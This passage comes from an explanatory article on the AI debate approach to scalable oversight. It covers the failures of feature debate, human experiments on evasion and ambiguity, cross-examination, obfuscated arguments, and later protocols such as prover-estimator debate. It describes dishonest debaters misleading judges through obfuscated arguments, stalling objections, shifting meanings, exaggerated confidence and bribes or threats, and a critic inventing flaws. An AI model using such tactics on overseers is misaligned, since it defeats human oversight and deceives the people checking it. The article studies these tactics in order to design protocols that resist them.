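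If the correct answer depends on at most $N$ features, it wins, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, it is no longer guaranteed to win. For some questions the winning answer can then be as wrong as possible, and for others it is off by ½ on average.

A false answer can win a debate when the truth takes longer to prove than the falsehood. Suppose a plan is safe exactly when ten independent conditions hold. All ten do hold, but the judge starts out considering each as likely as not. With five turns, the honest debater can prove five of them while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. Five conditions remain unproven, so the judge puts the chance that the plan is safe at $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Both debaters do best by giving that estimate from the start, even though the plan is safe.

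Other questions keep the judge undecided, or changing sides, until the end. If the question is whether the number of conditions that hold is odd or even, a single unseen condition can reverse the answer, so seeing the other nine doesn't help the judge. The problem looks worse if the judge expects conditions to fail and they keep turning out to hold, because the judge is then confident after every turn and reverses its opinion on the next one.

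A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that looks fatal but has an equally obscure fix. For example, the debater might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, when an expedited passport would solve the problem. Answering each such objection uses up one of the honest debater's turns, or several if the fix takes several facts to explain, and the judge may lose patience before the honest debater finishes. These objections are specific, true and easy to check. They lack substance only because they turn out not to matter, which the judge can't know in advance.

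Kovařík and Carey found that debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. If the judge's belief is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed weight. Both debaters use their strongest evidence, and who goes first doesn't matter. But a short debate can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the true side has ten pieces of evidence of weight 1, the false side has two of weight 3, and the judge starts out undecided. All the evidence together gives $10-6=4$, or a 98% probability for the true side. If each debater has only two turns, the total is $2-6=-4$, and the judge gives the true side a 2% probability.

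These failures come partly from a restriction in the model, where debaters can reveal features but can't make broader claims about them. If the honest debater can say "all ten conditions hold" and the opponent has to name one that fails, a single challenge settles the dispute. Repeated halving settles the odd-or-even dispute, as it did the prime count, and ten conditions need at most four splits. For evidence that has to be added up, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the total and the other challenge any part of it. Kovařík and Carey likewise regard broad claims that bind the debater who makes them as critical to debate's success. True statements alone won't protect the judge, so a lot depends on whether the protocol makes debaters commit to claims that an opponent can challenge.

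According to Kovařík and Carey's analysis, a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if swapping the speaking order makes a big difference to who wins. The pixel experiment fits this pattern, since the honest player won more often in the version where order mattered less. With six pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. With a committed liar, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

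### Judges weaker than the debaters

Feature debate goes wrong even when the judge reasons almost perfectly, and real judges also have biases. Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge's mistaken starting beliefs could make the worst cases in their analysis typical. They also note that a debater could try bribes or threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

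Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the proposer opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the critic's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The researchers suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, training people to judge better, and using debate only for questions on which judges are reliable.

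Irving and colleagues had a more hopeful answer to the worry that judges won't understand the subject. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference about objects the judge has never heard of. If both agree that there is only one A, that an A has only one B, and that the object in question is the B of an A, the judge can see that there is only one such object without knowing what an A or a B is. But they expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. If the opponent misses the flaw, a judge who checks only the form of the argument can't detect it.

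AI debaters are now far more persuasive than any system available in 2018. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports a result that would have been impossible then. This makes debate depend more heavily on the assumption that true claims keep some advantage when both sides are this persuasive. It doesn't by itself count against debate, because the method sets two strong persuaders against each other and their skills might cancel out.

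Researchers disagree about whether people can supervise much more capable systems at all. In August 2026 Irving debated the subject on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about controlling advanced AI. According to a transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems far more capable than people, to be more or less beyond current human institutions. Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim would apply to other alignment methods as well as AI debate.

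### Why competition alone is not enough

The remaining premises concern the reward and the effect of competing for it. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward to prevent collusion. If both debaters earned a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and never expose each other. A zero-sum reward removes the incentive to collude, but a critic can also earn it by inventing an error that the judge believes.

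It can also encourage debaters to gamble. A Go player who is behind will often start a large, risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expected losing debaters to do something similar. Some might look for a subtle argument with a small chance of being decisive, which would be useful, but others might try a misleading one.

Self-play has worked very well in games, where each player's progress gives the other a natural curriculum, and Irving and colleagues hoped debate would benefit in the same way. A program that wins more often at Go has become better at Go, because the rules decide who won. Debates are decided by a judge, so winning more of them shows that a model has become better at persuading that judge. Whether it has also become better at finding the truth depends on how hard the judge is to fool.

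The debaters also need to be well matched, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues point out that using one model for both roles makes the two sides equally capable. Even then, one side's job may be harder. For example, finding the flaw in a plausible proof may take more skill than writing the flawed proof.

Training also may not stabilise once it has produced honest debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying. Training debaters against earlier versions of each other can help, but it isn't certain to work.

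A small mathematical model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how competition can intensify without making arguments more substantive. Each debater has one unit of effort to divide between substance, $s$, and style, $t$, so $s+t=1$. Style here means anything that impresses the judge without bearing on the truth. The judge's response to a debater is

$$a\sqrt{s}+b\sqrt{t},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the judge's sensitivity to substance and to style. The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort on either one brings a smaller return. The debater who gets the higher response is more likely to win.

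A debater does best when moving a little effort from one use to the other would gain nothing, that is, when the two marginal returns are equal:

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{s}}=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{t}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{s}{t}=\frac{a^2}{b^2}.$$

With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the ratio is 4 to 1 and debaters put 80% of their effort into substance, compared with 20% when $a=1$ and $b=2$. Two equally good debaters each win half the time in both cases, so their win rates don't distinguish the two kinds of judge. Neither does the strength of the judge's response, which at the best split is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}=\sqrt5$ for both.

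A proposer trained alone on the judge's approval would also have the same best split between substance and style, because nothing the other debater does in this model changes the return on either. Giving both debaters more effort doesn't change the proportions. They would produce more substance, but with the second judge they would add four times as much style as substance.

Debate can improve on this only if the opponent's reply makes style less effective relative to substance. Suppose a good rebuttal exposes empty rhetoric to the second judge, cutting $b$ from 2 to 0.5 while $a$ stays at 1. The share of effort devoted to substance rises from 20% to 80%. But if replies cast doubt on sound points as effectively as on empty ones, $a$ and $b$ fall by the same proportion and the share stays at 20%.

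## What debates between people showed about evasion and irrefutable arguments

In 2019 an OpenAI team that included Irving began testing whether an opponent's reply exposes a bad argument, with people as both debaters and the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first results in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). They reasoned that if rules could stop physicists from winning over a layperson with lazy, wrong answers, similar rules might work for AI systems.

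The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline wouldn't show. When the dishonest debater found a way to win, the team worked out how, changed the rules and ran more debates.

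Neither this account nor its sequel gives the judges' accuracy under each set of rules. The evidence that a rule worked is mostly participants' impressions.

### Evasion

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what varying density meant, then asked an unrelated question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and both sides ended up repeating the most appealing parts of their case.

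More attentive judges wouldn't have solved this. As Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into. But the debaters know which mistake is real, so the team wrote rules that let them steer the judge towards it:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
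2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each decides whether to concede or challenge every objection it has received.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats.
5. The judge decides who won the final round, which should concern one narrow claim, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Under these rules, debaters can't ignore an awkward objection. They have to accept it or risk the whole debate on it. Dishonest debaters had also often set the terms of the discussion first, so the honest side could only attack. Having both sides present their cases at the same time addressed this problem.

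The new structure also gave dishonest debaters new ways to evade, which *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists with their remedies. When the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next topic, the dishonest one could return to the same question whenever it was picked, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. The remedy was to deduct points for each choice. Suppose a debater loses 5 points for choosing a topic and earns 50 for winning the debate. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose six topics and still finish 20 points ahead. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument won't reach a mistake however many topics it chooses. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

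Dishonest debaters also misled judges using only true claims, for example by breaking a physics problem down in an unhelpful way. The honest debater had to pick a claim to dispute, but none of them was false. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which overall answer was better given everything said so far, so that the honest debater could dispute whether the claims supported the dishonest debater's answer.

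Exaggerated confidence required a change to the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score based on how much probability each debater had put on the truth. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98)\approx0.02$ points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001)\approx5.3$ when it is false. The average is

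$$0.98\times0.02-0.02\times5.3\approx-0.09,$$

so exaggeration no longer pays.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Forcing debaters to defend specific claims made ambiguity much more useful to the dishonest side. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the ice, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes that weight, so the water level shouldn't move. But the ice does sink lower, which puts more of it under water. So "its displacement increases" is true if "its" means only the ice, but false if it means the ice and air together.

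When the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, the dishonest debater said it referred to the ice alone. When the honest debater attacked the step from displacement to spilling, the dishonest debater said the claim referred to the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch within 250 characters didn't work reliably. They couldn't penalize all vagueness either, because honest debaters are also vague when space is short.

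Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was impractical, because an opponent can take a debate in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to a colleague, Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened since. The team called this cross-examination. For AI debaters it works as follows:

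1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent puts a question to the copy, such as whether "displacement" meant the ice alone or the ice and air together.
3. The copy answers without seeing anything that came after the statement, so it doesn't know which step is under attack.
4. The opponent uses the answer to decide what to attack. If the copy says "ice alone", the claim is true but doesn't imply that water will spill. If it says "ice and air", the claim is false.
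5. The opponent can quote the exchange to the judge.

The live debater can anticipate an attack and change its meaning to avoid it. The copy can't anticipate the attack, so any answer it gives leaves one step of the argument exposed. If the copy answers at random, the opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge two contradictory answers. If it refuses to commit, the opponent can quote the refusal when the live debater later relies on the claim. This questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until someone quotes it.

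Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team looked for substitutes. In one substitute, a debater who got a surprising answer could take the debate back to the original statement, and both sides would replay it with the meaning settled. This needed good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. Another used teams of two, where a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered from the speaker's notes.

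Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it also extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems in which even a complete proof may be exponentially long. They worried about its effect on training, because a debater would need to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium. A reader objected that two copies of a model might not know the same things, since each would work on its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters could share internal computations as well as parameters, though how well this would work was uncertain.

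By August 2020 the team was confident enough to look for people who could beat the rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception, and who believed some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters in front of judges who had five minutes to decide the final round. The team accepted only judges who answered five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

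### Arguments that nobody can refute

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who can recognise the mistake once the meaning is fixed. Barnes had already been unable to do this when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the wrong step.

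A judge might still have preferred the point about perpetual motion. But the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary by narrowing the dispute to something small.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying. They called them obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three further conditions hold:

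- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that searching through it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Whether obfuscation works also depends on the judge. Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that one contains a flaw without being able to find it. The honest debater can reply that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Obfuscation works when the judge has no good reason to believe this reply, either because it is false or because the honest debater can't show that it is true.

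Barnes and Christiano's recipe is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both of these claims in the same way. In their example from formal logic, $F$ is the false conclusion, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unrelated statements that neither debater can check, each as likely to be true as false. The arrow $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then", and an "if … then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

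The dishonest debater claims $A$ and $A\Rightarrow F$, which together imply $F$. Exactly one of these is false, but finding out which would mean finding out whether $A$ is true. Each claim then gets two supporting claims:

- For $A$: claim 1 is $B\Rightarrow A$, and claim 2 is $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$.
- For $A\Rightarrow F$: claim 3 is $C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$, and claim 4 is $(C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F))\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$.

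| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | Claim 1 |
| false | false | either | Claim 2 |
| true | either | true | Claim 3 |
| true | either | false | Claim 4 |

Each of the four claims now has a 75% chance of being true, and exactly one is false. Another round of splitting gives eight claims with one false, and seven rounds from the start give 128. The debater didn't choose where to put the flaw and couldn't say which claim is false if asked.

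### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and neither debater knows which. A critic who has to challenge a single step will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100. In those cases the judge checks the step, finds nothing wrong and rules for the proposer.

Repeatedly halving the dispute doesn't help here. In the prime-counting game, the critic won because it knew which half contained the false count. Here it has to guess at every split, and the chance of guessing right seven times in a row is $(1/2)^7$, or 1 in 128. The honest debater is also charged for choosing a topic at each guess and seldom gets the money back.

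The counting game can go wrong this way if the debaters can count only short ranges exactly and have to estimate longer ones. Barnes and colleagues imagine a proposer who overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly, so that neither half of a split looks suspicious. If the excess is 8 and there are ten splits, at most 8 of the 1,024 final ranges contain an error. A critic who guesses at each split has at most a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one of them.

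A judge learns surprisingly little by checking more steps. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. After checking ten steps at random and finding them all correct, the judge should still put the chance of a flaw at $0.9/(1+0.9)$, or about 47%. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps will also find about one apparent error in an honest argument of that length, as many as the obfuscated argument really contains. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, and two of these arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the final steps to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

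Flaws in an argument are harder to find with random checks when fewer of them are enough to ruin the conclusion. If it takes at least 20 wrong steps out of 100 to make an argument invalid, ten random checks will find a wrong step in an invalid argument about 90% of the time. If a single wrong step is enough and there is only one, ten checks will find it 10% of the time.

Evasion and obfuscation call for different responses. An evasive debater avoids a question that it could answer, and a rule can require it to answer or lose. An obfuscating debater can answer every question consistently, define every term and defend any step the critic chooses. Almost every step is also specific, relevant and correct, so most of the argument looks substantive. The honest critic can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which gives the judge nothing to check. A critic falsely accusing a sound argument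 of containing a mistake could say the same. If training rewards only the verdict, a critic that can't find the real flaw may do better by inventing a specific one than by admitting that it can't find it.

Refusing to trust long arguments would stop the dishonest debater, but would also reject honest answers that have no short justification. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an example, a large number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. An honest debater can show that the number isn't prime with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and divides the possible factors into ranges that supposedly contain none. To find the false claim, the honest debater would have to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof contains an error, while admitting that it can't find the error. Barnes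 and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might explain that errors in such a proof are much easier to find than factors are. But they saw no similar way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in the physics debates.

### What the researchers concluded

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could check any knowledge supported by steps that people can follow, even if the full argument was far too long to write down. They concluded that this was too optimistic, because debaters with limited computing power can essentially establish only what they could verify with that power. In complexity theory terms, debate drops from NEXP to MA, the class of problems where one side writes out a whole proof of manageable length and a checker, who may choose at random what to check, verifies it. Such a proof can still be too long for an unaided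 person to understand, but many important decisions may have no justification short enough to write out.

Experts often know things they can't justify briefly to a layperson. A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, and an AI system may acquire similar habits from its training data. Explaining the reasons in steps a layperson can check could take far longer than the thinking behind the original answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) argues that the version of a computation a person can judge may be too long for the AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano suggested finding either a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably locate or a way besides debate to trust what models learn from data.

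There is little evidence about how common obfuscation would be. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct these arguments at will. They had written a number of them and judged by eye that the method seemed to work. One of the researchers also told a reader that they hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Better physicists might have been able to answer the arguments that defeated the team's honest debaters. But AI systems could be better than people at constructing such arguments, especially after training that rewards winning.

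The same reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researcher agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to run into the same difficulty, because an expert's suspicion may rest on a feel for how good physics arguments usually go. Another reader suggested making both sides write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

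Later researchers have taken the problem of obfuscated arguments seriously despite the limited evidence. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* called them the primary failure mode known from earlier research on debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a protocol called prover-estimator debate with avoiding them, but only for problems that divide into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

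## Protocols designed so that obfuscation does not pay

Obfuscated arguments succeed because finding the flaw takes far more computation than writing the argument. The 2018 complexity results don't capture this imbalance because they assume both debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers have since designed protocols in which an honest debater with realistic resources can win. Some require arguments whose flaws are easy to find, and others let the honest debater win without finding the flaws.

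### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set two limits on the resources a debate may use. The honest debater shouldn't need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the solution is. The honest debater must win within these limits even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

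The simplest version of their protocol has three moves:

1. The proposer answers the question and writes out every step of its argument.
2. The critic names one step as wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only the named step. The critic wins if it is wrong, and the proposer wins otherwise.

In this protocol, an honest critic can beat any false argument by predicting, at each step, what a careful person would say. This takes about as long as writing the argument did. If the critic falsely accuses a step of being wrong, the judge finds the step sound and the critic loses. The protocol is intended for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but experts can't read every draft in full, so the expert would read only the disputed sentence.

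Because people's judgements vary, another version of the protocol handles judgements that involve chance, a case that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. For each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then gets a random number from a copy of its opponent, and the two numbers together determine whether the step counts as a yes. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other side's number is random.

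Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would call it flawed. If the critic disputes this, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if roughly three quarters of them call it flawed.

Small errors in many such probabilities could add up to a large error in the conclusion. The guarantee therefore covers only procedures where a small shift in the probability of every judgement moves the final result by at most $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements then depends on $K$ but not on the length of the argument. Even when $K=1$, though, the constants in the protocol, taken literally, imply about 20 million judgements for a single challenge. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of judgements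 grows, but not for planning how many to collect in practice.

The bigger sacrifice is that the proposer has to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up repeatedly narrowing the dispute, which was supposed to let debate handle arguments too long to write. Debate can then handle roughly the problems in the class MA, as Barnes and Christiano had concluded in 2020 for debate between limited debaters. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgements are wrong.

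### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, brings back the narrowing and gives the critic an easier job. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares obfuscation to submitting a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the program has bugs without being able to locate one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. The proposer is now called the prover, and the critic is called the estimator because it only has to say how likely each part is to be right.

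The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected protocol, which works as follows. The prover first answers yes or no to the question, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it. Each round then has six steps:

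1. The prover says whether $p$, the estimator's probability for the current claim, is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. A rule agreed in advance turns the marks into an outcome $o$ for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
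5. The prover earns $w\,s\,(o-p)$ and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $s$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right".
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The weight $w$ starts small and grows by a fixed factor each round until it reaches 1 at the end.

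For example, suppose a prover defends a false claim by saying that three subclaims together establish it. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Under the older rules the critic would have to choose one to attack, and would choose a true one two times out of three. The estimator instead gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These statements are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in that round. Each subclaim now has a probability of 2/3, and the prover has to pick one and say which way that number is off. If a human then judges the subclaim, the prover's reward is:

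| Prover's challenge | If the subclaim is true (2/3 chance) | If it is false (1/3 chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 is too low | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 is too high | −1/3 | +2/3 | 0 |

A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't gain on average, even by splitting further. If every chosen subclaim is split into three in the same way, after seven splits the estimator will give each remaining piece a probability above 99.9%. The human judge will almost certainly find the last piece true, as happened with the obfuscated physics arguments, but the estimator already predicted that, so the prover gains almost nothing.

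The estimator has to specify how the three subclaims depend on each other, as well as the probability of each. If it treated them as independent, the chance that all three hold would be $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. That would contradict its estimate of 0 for the main claim, and the prover could gain by arguing that 0 is too low.

A prover that knew which subclaim was false could also benefit by picking it and calling 2/3 too high. When a reader raised this in a comment on the 2025 post, Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might. He expected that a stronger prover could make arguments a weaker estimator couldn't defend against.

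The guarantee has two parts. An honest prover can earn a small positive average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the right answer to every subclaim it raises and its arguments are stable, a condition explained below. For any strategy a dishonest prover adopts, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to what it would earn from its correct answers alone. The prover therefore answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then plays its best response.

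The estimator may be much larger than "comparable" suggests. The bound on its size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split, and this factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator through a process that needs the right answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this process can't be run in practice. So the theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

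### Arguments that hinge on every step

A split is stable if modest doubts about the subclaims produce only modest doubt about the conclusion. Formally, it is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of the published studies support it, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, a single wrong study overturns the conclusion and $\rho$ is 50. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a $\rho$ of 100. The corrected protocol sets the growth of the reward weights equal to the largest $\rho$ it allows.

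An unstable argument fails even when it is true. Suppose a sound argument has 100 necessary steps, and the protocol has one split and tolerates a $\rho$ of 4. If the estimator honestly agrees with the conclusion, the prover gets the opening reward of 1/16. But the estimator can deny the conclusion and say that exactly one of the 100 steps is false, with each equally likely. The prover knows that all the steps are true, but the estimator has given each one a probability of 99%. Calling this too low earns the prover only 0.01, so the estimator loses less by lying than it would by being honest.

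Setting $\rho$ to 100 would remove this loophole by making the weights grow faster, but the opening reward would have to be much smaller. With five rounds of splitting, an honest prover would be guaranteed only a trillionth of the largest possible reward, compared with 1/4,096 when $\rho$ is 4. Splitting more gradually doesn't help much either, because halving a 100-step argument seven times gives a $\rho$ of only 2 at each split, but the effects multiply to $2^7=128$.

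The mistake in the 2025 theorem was in its definition of this condition. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's probability given the ones before it, whereas the corrected definition limits changes in its overall probability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

Barnes, whose experiments had exposed the obfuscation problem, praised the 2025 work but thought its title was misleading. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had published. They had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and prover-estimator debate does something similar with unstable arguments. Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation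 is. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the AI Security Institute, disagreed because many people had assumed that obfuscation would also let false arguments win.

How much this matters depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it, although a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several separate lines of evidence instead of one long chain. Mathematical proofs seem a poor fit because every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and keeping debate for questions that rest on accumulated evidence.

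### Random checks in place of criticism

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same stable problems with a simpler procedure. Its four researchers are Brown-Cohen and the three who corrected the earlier theorem. The proposer states its answer, and then each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. It loses at once if its answers don't imply what it said about the current claim.
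2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. The proposer loses if the result is above a limit $\rho$.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

A human judges the last subclaim, and the proposer wins if its answer was right.

The calculation gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the $\rho$ in the definition of stability. When 66 of 99 studies support the drug, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the critic picks one of them at random. If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong too, so the critic has at least a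 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a wrong one. When only 50 of the 99 support the drug, each of those gets a weight of 1, the total is 50, and a proposer facing a limit of 4 loses without any study being checked.

A proposer whose original answer is false loses a debate with $d$ rounds at least $1/\rho^d$ of the time. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that is at least once in 64 debates. An honest proposer with stable arguments never loses. A single verdict is weak evidence because a dishonest proposer may win 63 debates out of 64, but 293 repetitions would catch the dishonest proposer 99% of the time. Each repetition takes one human judgement, whereas checking every branch of the argument, with 99 subclaims per split, would mean checking 970,299 pieces.

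Honest play is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning probabilities may depend in a complicated way on the prover's behavior, so the estimator has to keep learning as the prover changes. Here the critic's best strategy depends only on the argument's structure. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. The researchers expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training, but they report no experiments. A proposer in training might also struggle to learn from the difference between winning every time and winning 98% of the time.

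The critic in this protocol needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but it doesn't have to know whether any of them is true or find anything wrong. An honest critic behaves much like the one that told the judge to look hard at a derivative, except that it chooses the place at random and doesn't hint that anything is wrong there. The protocol puts the pressure to be substantive on the proposer, which has to support its answer with enough separate evidence that a few random checks would expose a lie.

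The same paper shows that better rules alone can't do much more. If debaters can use human judgement only by querying it, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as $\rho^d$. For a claim that depends on all 100 of its steps, a critic and judge must together check at least 80 steps to be right 90% of the time.

Some of these problems may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, these protocols work when the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, or when the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is closely related to stability, which makes sense because a judge who understood the structure of an argument could also choose the random checks.

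### An attempt to train the game

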